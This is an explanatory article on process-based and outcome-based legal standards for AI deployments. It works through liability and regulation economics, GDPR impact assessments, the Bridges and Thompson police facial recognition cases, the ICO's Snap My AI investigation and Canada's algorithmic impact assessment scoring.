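# Process-based and outcome-based legal standards for judging AI deployments

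## Process standards, outcome standards and the forms between them

A process standard is a legal test that an organisation using artificial intelligence (AI) on people meets by taking required steps, such as assessing, documenting, auditing or supervising its system, whatever the results. An outcome standard applies to the system's actual effects on people. Accident law mostly deals with harm that has already occurred, while many recent AI laws require organisations to study and document a system before anyone complains about it. Some standards mix process and outcome tests, and a single statute can combine several forms.

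The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer, bank, shop or welfare agency might.

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys a program to screen the CVs. The program scores each application and rejects those with low scores before anyone reads them. It marks down gaps in employment, so it rejects a well-qualified applicant who had been ill for two years. Whether the employer has acted unlawfully depends on which of four standards applies.

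Under a process standard, an official checks the employer's file for an impact assessment (a written analysis, made before use, of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards), test results, and the name of someone who supervises the program. If all three are there, the employer has complied, regardless of the applicant's rejection.

A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as a maximum error rate, which an official can test before or after harm occurs. To test a CV-screening program, the official runs it on CVs that experts have already graded and counts the qualified applicants it rejects. If the limit is 5% and 2,000 qualified people apply each year, the program can reject 100 of them, possibly including the applicant who had been ill, and still pass.

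A court applies a reasonableness standard only after harm has occurred, when it hears the applicant's claim and decides whether the employer's precautions were adequate given what the employer knew or should have known. If a cheap test would have revealed the penalty for employment gaps and the employer never ran one, the employer loses the case.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The court needs to find only that the program wrongly deprived the applicant of her chance, so it has no reason to read the employer's file. This is the purest outcome standard of the four. Discrimination law has another outcome standard, disparate impact, under which a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful without intent to discriminate.

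The four standards part company when good preparation meets a bad result, or the reverse:

| Does the employer face a penalty or a claim? | Careful, no one harmed | Careful, applicant harmed | Careless, no one harmed | Careless, applicant harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process standard | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Performance standard | Only if the error rate is over the limit | Only if over the limit | Only if over the limit | Only if over the limit |
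| Reasonableness standard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Strict liability | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A reasonableness standard depends on both process and outcome, so it penalises only carelessness that ends in harm. If a careful employer's program still harms an applicant, the employer is liable only under strict liability. A careless employer who happens to harm no one is not liable under either standard, and only a process standard reliably covers that case.

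Under a process standard, a "careful" employer is one that took the steps on the list. But an employer that took and documented every step can still lose under a reasonableness standard, because a court can decide that the list was too short or that the employer ignored what the tests showed.

The phrase "outcome-based" also has a second meaning in the legal literature. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use it for duties to achieve a stated result, which they contrast with duties to use care and skill. They put European data protection law and UK financial regulation in this class because a firm's reasons for failing to achieve the result are, at least in theory, irrelevant. A firm can break such a duty without hurting anyone. In March 2023, for example, the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, because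 it was putting personal data into its answers without a legitimate ground, and the authority did not have to show that the answers had injured anyone.

This kind of duty is closer to a performance standard than to liability for harm. Reed and colleagues add that, in practice, regulators issue guidance, treat firms that follow it more leniently, and end up requiring something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but much less strict than an absolute duty.

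### Rules on technology, performance and management

A legislature that wants to act before harm occurs must decide which part of a firm's work to regulate. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divided the options by stage. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts, and prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules apply to the output, and set a required result but let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage, and require the firm to study its own risks, write its own controls, and check and document them.

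For the CV program, a technology-based rule might forbid the software from reading names or postcodes. The 5% error limit is a performance-based rule. A management-based rule would make the employer list the ways the program could discard good applicants, choose tests and remedies for each, and keep records that an inspector can read. Technology-based and management-based rules are both process standards as defined above. None of the three types depends on an injured person bringing a claim.

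The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules for meat and poultry plants are an example of the management-based type. The department issued them partly because its inspectors, who relied on sight and smell, could not easily detect microbes. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor those points, and correct the cause whenever a reading falls outside its limit. The plant does not need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

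Other management-based rules are much looser. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to analyse how they use them and to write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify. The public cannot read these plans and firms do not have to carry them out, so this process standard amounts to a duty to think about the problem.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the type of rule that suits an industry depends on what it costs the government to measure harmful output and to identify good methods of reducing it. If officials can measure the output at low cost, performance-based rules are workable and usually cheaper than prescribing equipment, since each firm can pick the least costly method. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, officials can identify a good method once and require it of everyone. Management-based rules have their strongest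 justification where neither condition holds, because firms know far more than the government about their own risks. But firms have little motive to spend money on public goals or to reveal what they know, so Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits of these rules as only potential. The benefits depend on whether the regulator can make firms plan seriously and carry out their plans.

On one influential view, AI belongs in that last category. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, the law professor Coglianese and the computer scientist Crum (2025) begin by observing that regulation works by generalising, and so assumes a fairly stable class of products with a known set of problems. AI systems differ in purpose, architecture, training data and the settings in which people use them, and developers keep changing them. The harms vary as much, from a road death to a teenager's exposure to material about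 suicide to a hiring program that favours men.

A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. If regulators banned all racial variables from AI models, a model could still discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race, and its developer might no longer be able to detect this. Coglianese and Crum therefore prefer a "leash", which would require the firm to document the system's uses and goals, identify how it could fail, test it, monitor it and revise the plan, and would let outside auditors or regulators inspect the work.

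They leave room for the other types. They note that an AI-assisted car brake could reasonably have to pass the same performance test as any other brake, because its task is narrow and well defined. The CV program's task is also narrow, but its errors are harder to measure. An employer never learns how the people it turned away would have done the job, so it can't tell how often the program wrongly rejects someone. The 5% limit worked above only because experts had graded the CVs in advance, and experts disagree. The share of each group that the program selects is much easier to count, so it is more practical to regulate than errors.

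Management-based rules look best where the regulator cannot measure results, but such a regulator will also struggle to tell a plan that works from one that merely reads well. Studies of these rules for food and toxic pollution report reductions in risk, yet Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that without continuing oversight firms may produce the required analyses only as a formality. They propose auditing, but auditors also need a standard to judge against, and if they check only that the documents exist, the audit does not show whether the plans work. Reed and colleagues object on similar grounds to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, whose duties they think tend to become box-ticking.

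No single figure would suit every employer's CV program, but food safety rules suggest a partial solution. A meat plant sets its own numerical limits, and an inspector holds the plant to them. An employer could likewise commit to a figure for its own program, and an auditor could check whether the program meets it.

### Regulation beforehand or liability afterwards

All of these rules apply before harm occurs, and the alternative is to let people sue afterward. The standard account of when each works better comes from the economic analysis of accidents. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors in the choice: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that ordinary accidents should be left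 mainly to liability, and that serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation.

What firms know is usually a reason to prefer liability, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will use its knowledge to prevent it, and no official has to work out the right precaution. With AI, that knowledge is split between organisations. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer knows a model's limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use it, while the organisation using the model knows its own use well but may not know the failure modes. The builder of the CV program knows what data it learned from and the employer knows the job and the applicants, but neither could easily foresee alone that the program would penalise applicants for a period of illness.

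A rule that forces the provider to pass on its test results brings those pieces of information together in advance, while a lawsuit against the employer does little to achieve this. A regulator can also learn things that no single firm knows. If fifty employers report the same fault, the regulator learns that the fault lies in the product.

A multinational employer can compensate every applicant it wrongs. A small company that sells the same program to hundreds of employers may not be able to, because one flaw recurs with every customer. If the program wrongly costs 2,000 people 10,000 each, the harm is 20 million, and a supplier with assets of 5 million can cover a quarter of it. This risk is realistic because, according to Reed and colleagues, the businesses that adapt a general model to a particular use are often smaller than those that train it, and their versions are the ones in use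 where harm occurs.

Whether victims will sue depends heavily on the kind of harm. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, both the injury and the car that caused it are obvious. A rejected job applicant may not know that a program read her CV, let alone that it misjudged her, and her loss may be smaller than the cost of a lawyer. Shavell's earlier working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), explains that injurers can escape suit because harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. Shavell had health and environmental risks in mind, but both reasons also apply to automated rejection.

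Liability has an advantage in administrative cost because courts and lawyers are needed only when something goes wrong. Assessments and audits cost money for every system, including the many that would never have hurt anyone, so requiring them of a program that recommends films would be wasteful. Liability's advantage shrinks where harm is frequent, small and similar from case to case, as is likely in hiring. One audit of a CV-screening program then costs less than hundreds of separate lawsuits about it.

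Three of the four conditions favor setting rules beforehand for the CV program. The fourth, knowledge, normally favors the opposite, but here it is too scattered to do so strongly. For a self-driving car run by a wealthy company, payment and suits point more towards the opposite approach, though the severity of the harm is still a reason to test the car first.

### The incentive arithmetic

The conditions on payment and suits have an exact form. Write $x$ for what a firm spends on care, $p(x)$ for the chance of an accident at that level of care, and $h$ for the harm if one happens. Society does best when the firm minimises

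$$x + p(x)\,h$$

Let $q$ be the chance that a victim sues successfully, and $y$ the firm's assets. A firm that faces strict liability will instead minimise

$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min\{h, y\}$$

The two expressions coincide only if every victim recovers and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm takes too little care.

Suppose a precaution costs 20,000 and cuts the chance of a 1,000,000 harm from 5% to 1%. Expected harm falls by 40,000, from 50,000 to 10,000, so a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would take the precaution. If only one victim in four recovers, the firm's expected payments fall by just 10,000, from 12,500 to 2,500, and it skips the precaution. It would break even if half of victims recovered. The firm would also skip the precaution if every victim sued but its assets were only 250,000, because its expected payments would again fall by just 10,000.

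A reasonableness standard does slightly better. A firm that takes the precaution owes nothing even if harm follows, so it weighs the 20,000 cost against the full 12,500 in expected liability rather than the 10,000 difference. It still skips the precaution, but the break-even recovery rate drops to 40%.

Courts could in principle correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If one victim in four recovers for a harm of 1,000,000, an award of four times the harm restores the original incentive, provided the firm can pay 4,000,000. A firm with assets of 1,000,000 cannot, so the larger award does not change its incentive.

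A regulator can order the precaution, but it does not know each firm's circumstances and, in Shavell's model, has to set one standard for all. For an employer whose program could do at most 100,000 of harm, the precaution still costs 20,000 but prevents only 4,000 of expected harm. For an employer whose program could do 10,000,000 of harm, the same precaution may be far too little. The best uniform standard suits a firm of average risk, so it is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

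In Shavell's model, regulation alone works better than liability alone when incentives to avoid liability are weak enough or firms are similar enough, and liability alone works better otherwise. Using both is better than either alone in a wide range of intermediate cases. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of suits leads the riskier firms to exceed it. If incentives are too weak, however, no firm does more than the rule requires, and liability adds nothing. The published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), kept the conclusion that joint use is generally advantageous.

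The model overstates the effect of regulation because it assumes that a firm must meet the standard before it can operate. A real firm weighs the chance of inspection, so a process standard that no one enforces has the same weakness as a legal right that no one uses. In the example, liability already makes the precaution worth 10,000 to the firm, so any expected fine above 10,000 is enough to make the firm take it. A fine of 250,000 with a 5% chance of inspection gives an expected fine of 12,500, which is enough. With a 1% chance, the expected fine is only 2,500, and the firm skips the precaution, as it did under liability alone.

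### What risk regulation leaves out

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to act before harm occurs. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, found that legislators in the United States and the European Union were converging on risk regulation, which aims to estimate and reduce harm in advance across a whole system. She distinguished several models of it. One is the heavily quantitative risk assessment that US agencies developed from the 1960s to the 1980s. Another gives the public a means of oversight, as US environmental impact law does. A third, from Britain, directs regulators' effort to the largest risks. In a fourth, corporate risk management, firms follow voluntary standards. The models differ in how binding they are and in whom the organisation must answer to, so two laws that both require a "risk assessment" may have little else in common.

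Kaminski illustrates the benefit of treating harm as a risk with the first documented case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Seen as an individual harm, Elaine Herzberg's death was the fault of the human operator, who appeared to be looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the operator, and Uber, which ran the car, settled with the family. Seen as a risk, the crash had causes that no single trial would address. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and overridden the automatic braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. Volvo's tests indicated that its system would have avoided the crash in 17 of 20 cases. Kaminski thinks the systemic description is in many ways the correct one.

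She objects to what risk regulation leaves out. It generally assumes that someone will use the technology and tries to fix its problems, but a company can also decide not to use it. In 2014 Amazon built a recruitment program and trained it on ten years of CVs, in which most of the successful applicants were men. The team noticed in 2015 that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon decided not to use it. A law that requires an assessment and a list of mitigations rarely leads to that decision.

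Risk regulation also works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify, and it can make a policy decision look like a technical one. For example, the 5% limit on the CV program looks like an engineering tolerance, but it determines how many qualified people an employer may reject by mistake.

The largest omission in process standards is compensation. If the employer never wrote its impact assessment, a regulator may fine it, but the money goes to the state. If it did write one, it owes nobody anything. Either way, the applicant is not compensated. Kaminski adds that the light-touch risk regulation common in AI law lacks the feedback of tort law (the part of private law that covers civil wrongs), in which each new lawsuit can bring an unforeseen kind of failure before a judge. She also warns that attempts to make risk regulation more responsive are open to capture by the industries it covers.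 This is a strong argument for keeping some liability alongside process duties, but a weaker one for relying on liability alone, because if one victim in four recovers, the other three still go uncompensated.

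## Data protection impact assessments under European and UK law

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has required organisations to write an impact assessment before they use personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The regulation is not specifically about AI, and the duty applies to security cameras in a shopping centre as well as to a program that scores CVs. But a system that makes decisions about people has to process data about them, so the duty covered AI years before the EU had a general AI law. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation after it left the EU. Two British disputes, one over police cameras and one over a chatbot, show how courts and regulators examine these assessments.

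### What the organisation must write

The duty to carry out an assessment falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A controller may be a deployer, such as an employer that screens applicants with a bought-in program, or a provider, such as a company that offers its own chatbot to the public.

The controller first has to decide whether it needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) at all. Under Article 35 it does if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and the use of new technology weighs in favour. The UK text of the article, under the heading *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, names three kinds of processing that always qualify:

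- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- large-scale use of criminal records or of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

The CV program belongs to the first kind, so the employer must finish a DPIA before the program processes any CVs. The DPIA must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to that purpose, assess the risks to applicants, and set out measures to address those risks. In a good DPIA for a program that marks down gaps in employment, the employer would record that the program scores work history, consider whether a simpler method would do, recognize that people who have been ill may lose out, and propose a remedy. But the article sets no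 maximum rate of wrongful rejections, and an employer could complete all four parts without measuring that rate.

If the controller has a data protection officer, it must ask for the officer's advice, but Article 35 does not require it to follow that advice. The controller must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", and check whether it is following the DPIA when the risk changes.

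Under Article 36, a controller whose DPIA indicates a high risk must consult the regulator before it starts processing. The regulator has up to eight weeks to respond, and can take six more for a complex case. If it thinks the plan would break the law, it must give written advice, and it may use its enforcement powers. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the duty to consult covers any high risk or only a risk that stays high after the controller has applied its safeguards. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the narrower reading. Under that reading, the controller's own rating of the remaining risk determines whether it has to consult the regulator.

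Most DPIAs have few outside readers. Articles 35 and 36 do not require the controller to publish the document or routinely send it to anyone. The regulator can demand a copy, and a claimant may see one in court, usually after something has gone wrong. Neither article entitles a rejected job applicant to read the employer's DPIA.

A controller that neglects its duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) risks a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is half the maximum for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles. The lawyer Helbing notes in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)* that the controller may also face a claim for damages, and that a controller which concludes it needs no DPIA must still record that conclusion.

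### Police cameras in Cardiff

When UK police forces process data to enforce the law, their duty to carry out an impact assessment comes from section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 instead of the GDPR. Section 64 replicates the terms of Article 35. The leading case on it, *Bridges v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), is also one of the most detailed rulings anywhere on what a public body must do before it uses AI on the public.

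South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Officers mounted cameras on vans or poles, and software measured each passing face and compared it with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score passed a set threshold, the software raised an alert, and an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The system deleted unmatched faces at once. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces, almost all of them of people who were of no interest to the police.

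Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice. On a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, the system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. At a defence exhibition in March 2018, it produced one match, which was correct, and police made no arrests. Bridges was not on a watchlist, and no officer spoke to him. He sued with support from the campaign group Liberty and lost on every point in the Divisional Court in 2019. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

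| Question | Who won | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did clear rules govern who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went? | Bridges | Individual officers had too much discretion over both |
| Was the use of the cameras proportionate? | Police | The potential benefit was great and the effect on Bridges negligible |
| Was the DPIA adequate? | Bridges | It assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life |
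| Did the force have the policy document that the 2018 Act requires? | Police | Both deployments came before the Act, and the court left the document's adequacy undecided |
| Had the force met its equality duty? | Bridges | It had never found out whether the software was biased |

Bridges lost on proportionality, the issue that came closest to an outcome test. His lawyers argued that the court should count the effect on everyone whose face the cameras had scanned. The judges answered that he had complained only about the effect on himself, and that a negligible intrusion does not carry more weight because it happens to many people. On that reasoning, an outcome standard can miss a harm that is tiny for each person but widespread.

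The court found the DPIA deficient, but on narrower grounds than its critics had argued. The Information Commissioner, who intervened in the case, complained that the police force had barely considered privacy and had not dealt with the risks of false matches or of racial and gender bias. The court thought some of the criticisms unfair and others outside the ground of appeal. Its finding followed from its earlier decision that the rules left the police too much discretion. One watchlist category covered "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police, and no document limited where the cameras could be used. Their use therefore breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Because the DPIA assumed there was no breach, it could not have properly assessed the risks or the measures needed against them.

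*Bridges* gives little guidance on how thorough a DPIA has to be, because a far more careful document with the same legal mistake would presumably have failed too. The Divisional Court had offered a more general test, under which a controller must exercise reasonable judgment after reasonable enquiry, and fails if its approach is "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking". This resembles a reasonableness standard, but a court can apply it without anyone having been harmed.

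### A breach without proof of bias

The equality ruling went further. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 obliges public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges complained that the police had never tried to find out whether the software discriminated. He did not claim that it did, and the court saw no clear evidence of it. The police wrote only one equality assessment, in April 2017, and headed it "Initial Assessment".

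Both sides accepted that the duty is one "of process and not outcome". The court defended such duties on the grounds that good processes tend to produce better decisions and make authorities accountable whatever the result. It added that this duty reassures people of every race and sex that officials considered their interests. It also said that the duty requires more than ticking boxes, and that an authority lacking the relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it.

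South Wales Police offered an officer's review of 290 alerts from about a year of deployments. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 (66%) were false, and of the 102 for women, 84 (82%) were false. Nearly everyone who set off an alert, true or false, was white. The officer concluded that he had seen no bias. The court found that his figures could not show whether the system was biased, because nobody knew how many men and women, or people of each race, had walked past the cameras.

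The same false alerts could show a bias against men or against women, depending on how many of each passed. Suppose 100,000 people passed in total. If half were women, the software wrongly flagged 1.7 of every 1,000 women and 2.5 of every 1,000 men. If only a quarter were women, it wrongly flagged 3.4 of every 1,000 women and 1.7 of every 1,000 men. The police could not supply the actual totals because the system deleted unmatched faces to protect privacy.

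An overall limit on errors would not have helped either. The force's own procedures set a limit on false alerts of one in 1,000, but a system can stay within such a limit while most of its errors fall on one group.

The software's manufacturer said its training data included roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the details. An expert for Bridges replied that no one could rule out bias without them. The court did not decide who was right. It held that commercial confidentiality may be understandable but does not excuse a public authority, which cannot delegate the duty to its supplier. The police also relied on the officer who checked each match. The judges pointed out that people also misidentify faces, and that checking individual matches did not answer the complaint that the force had no information about bias.

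Bridges had shown that the police were careless but had not proven harm, and only a process standard reliably covers such cases. His only remedy was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which the parties agreed was enough.

### A wrong match in London

The next major challenge involved a more serious complaint. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the Metropolitan Police's cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, went to court.

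The High Court dismissed the claim in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) on 21 April 2026. The claimants had challenged only the force's September 2024 policy, adopted after the incident, and only on the ground that it left officers too much discretion. The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at crime hotspots, in security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. It sets criteria for watchlists, requires senior authorisation, and makes officers assess proportionality before every deployment. The court held that the policy did not have the gaps that had caused South Wales Police to lose its case.

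The claimants also offered expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked. The judges refused to admit them because neither point affected whether the policy was lawful. Thompson's mistaken stop was also irrelevant, since a clear and foreseeable policy can still produce wrong matches. The claimants brought no equality or proportionality challenge. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Big Brother Watch has since raised money for an appeal through its page *Facial recognition fight*.

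According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed fixed live facial recognition cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. In June 2026, the force planned to bring such cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

### Snap's five assessments

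The ICO's investigation of Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, tested the GDPR duty itself. Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models, for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. While only subscribers had access, about 35% of My AI's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17.

Snap's DPIA was dated three days before the launch. When the ICO informally asked for it in May, Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and that the company was "not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO then issued a formal demand and obtained four successive versions, at first partly redacted. It assessed them in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

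In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice proposing to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the company produced an adequate DPIA. The ICO provisionally found that the first four versions of the DPIA had not properly described the processing, weighed the effect of using generative AI, or assessed the risks to teenagers of targeted advertising and of sharing sensitive data. The risk tables gave one-word ratings without reasons.

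The ICO also thought at first that Snap should have consulted it. All four versions rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it as "accepted", and Snap went ahead without telling the regulator. Snap said this was a clerical error: its staff had settled on "medium" at meetings in February 2023, but someone had recorded the wrong rating and nobody noticed as it passed from one version to the next. The ICO noted some inconsistency in this account and found it odd that a process Snap called rigorous had repeated the mistake four times, but it accepted the explanation, which a senior executive backed with a signed witness statement. Because the correct rating was "medium", Snap had no duty to consult.

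In November 2023, nearly nine months after the launch, Snap sent the ICO a fifth DPIA. It traced step by step what data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It examined seven risks, gave reasons for each rating, explained which other safeguards Snap had rejected, and assessed the risks to teenagers against all 15 principles of the ICO's code on children's data. In May 2024 the ICO found that this version complied and closed the case without an enforcement notice. The ICO judged Snap's compliance as of the date of the fifth version, so it did not decide whether Snap had broken the law between the launch and that date.

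The changes for users are less clear than the changes to the DPIA. In February 2024 Snap told the ICO that it had recently altered its privacy policy, its Family Centre for parents, and the notice shown to first-time users of My AI. Unlike earlier versions, the fifth DPIA also listed protections specific to teenagers. Clearer notices matter because Snap had removed, without explanation, a warning against sharing confidential or sensitive information, even though users were sharing it.

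None of this shows that My AI became safer. The ICO said that it had not endorsed Snap's reasoning. For example, Snap had concluded that people would be "more tentative" with a chatbot than with older online services, and the ICO counted this as evidence that Snap had considered the matter, without deciding whether it was true. The ICO also did not rule on Snap's legal grounds for using the data, or on Snap's practice of keeping most conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account. In its closing announcement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with such risks before bringing products to market. Snap had launched My AI before completing its analysis, and faced an investigation but no order.

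The case also points to an incentive to understate risk. The ICO cited Snap's own "high" rating among its reasons for investigating. Candidly recording a serious remaining risk gives the regulator evidence and creates a duty to consult it. A company can avoid both by writing "medium", unless someone examines its reasons. Reed and colleagues describe a similar problem with monitoring, which can leave a careful firm more exposed than one that does none.

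### From results to due diligence

Much of the GDPR outside Articles 35 and 36 sets results that the controller must achieve, such as processing data lawfully and fairly. Article 5 also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it has achieved them. In the view of Reed and colleagues, enforcement policy and the limits of internal controls are weakening these duties into requirements of due diligence.

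Regulators that have published guidance often state or imply in their enforcement policies that a firm which followed it need only correct a failure going forward. The firm's main task is then to build internal controls, which can at best reduce risk. That makes it hard for the regulator to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. The ICO also promises in its policy to take account of a firm's willingness to report its own failures and co-operate.

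Snap's case fits this description, although a DPIA was a process duty from the start. The ICO noted that its DPIA guidance is not legally binding, but then checked the fifth version of Snap's DPIA against it heading by heading. A firm in Snap's position therefore has good reason to treat the guidance as if it were law.

Following guidance offers little protection to a firm whose basic activity is unlawful. Authorities in France, the UK, Italy and Greece all took action against Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion facial images for its recognition service. They held the company responsible even though software had collected the images automatically. The Dutch authority similarly refused to let the country's tax administration blame a poorly understood model, and later fined the administration.

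The EU may soon change the DPIA duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two packages of amendments, one for the AI Act and one, the Digital Omnibus, for other laws including the GDPR. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *EU AI Act* (2026), Parliament and Council had formally adopted the AI package by 1 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus had not been adopted, because disagreement over its content had delayed a Council vote planned for 29 June. The Commission's draft of the Omnibus would replace national lists of processing that does or does not need a DPIA with EU-wide ones, and would introduce a common template and method. It would not alter UK law, or the separate fundamental rights impact assessment that the AI Act requires of some deployers. A common template would make DPIAs easier to compare, but a regulator may find it hard to penalise a firm that has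 completed every part of it.

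## Algorithmic impact assessments for government systems in Canada and the United States

Since 2019, Canada's federal government has required its departments to write and publish a document similar to a DPIA for automated systems. Organisations usually don't publish their DPIAs.

The idea of algorithmic impact assessments comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead. An agency that finds serious damage may still proceed. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", which makes it a process standard.

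The law professor Andrew Selbst applied the idea to software in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), proposing that police forces write "algorithmic impact statements" before they adopt predictive tools. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), a report by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues for the AI Now Institute in New York, turned the idea into a procedure for public agencies. An agency would assess its systems for unfairness and bias, disclose them before buying them, and take public comments. It would also let outside researchers study the effects over time, and people could challenge an assessment they thought inadequate.

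### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It is an instruction from the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, not a statute. It covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive covers simple sets of rules as well as neural networks, and includes systems that only assist an official. Systems still in testing are exempt.

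At first the directive protected only people outside the government. *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* (Reevely, 2021) reported, from an unpublished internal review, that the directive did not apply when the Department of National Defence tried two AI services to find job applicants for a diversity campaign. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), amendments in April 2023 extended the directive to internal services. A federal department that bought the CV-screening program would now have to assess it.

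A senior official, normally an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the assessment. The department completes a questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The score from the answers places the system at one of four levels, which determines what else the department has to do.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
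| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Explanation | General account of common results | Given to the person with each refusal | Given to the person with each refusal | Given to the person with each refusal |
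| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person must make the final decision | A person must make the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Canada adopted only part of the 2018 proposal. Experts review the more serious systems, but the department chooses the experts, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). The directive provides no public comment period and no way to challenge the assessment itself, though clients can use whatever appeal exists against the decision.

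### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Most of the risk points are for data (55) and effects on people and the environment (52). The mitigation questions cover matters such as whom the department consulted, whether the system keeps an audit trail, how a client can appeal, and how the department protects privacy and checks its data.

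Let $R$ be the risk score and $M$ the mitigation score. The current score $C$, which sets the level once divided by 169, is

$$C = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 = 61.6 \\ 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \ge 61.6 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the department's answers about the CV program give a risk score of 92, which is 54% of the maximum and puts the program at Level III. The department gets no deduction with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 it gets the full 15%, which lowers the score to 78.2, or 46%, and moves the program to Level II. Level III requires a person to make the final decision on each application and the head of the department to approve the system. Level II requires neither, so the program can reject applicants by itself.

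Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment deducts 15% from a system's risk score once the system earns 62 mitigation points. The deduction can move any system with a risk score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and any from 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. The 62nd point might come from a consultation or a better record of who changed what, and the program using the system may still reject exactly as many qualified people as before.

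The deduction reasonably rewards departments for adopting safeguards early, and it is too small to move a system down two levels. The measures the directive then requires at each level do not lower the score; only a new assessment can change it. But each department must complete a second assessment before launch, and by then it knows how many points it is short.

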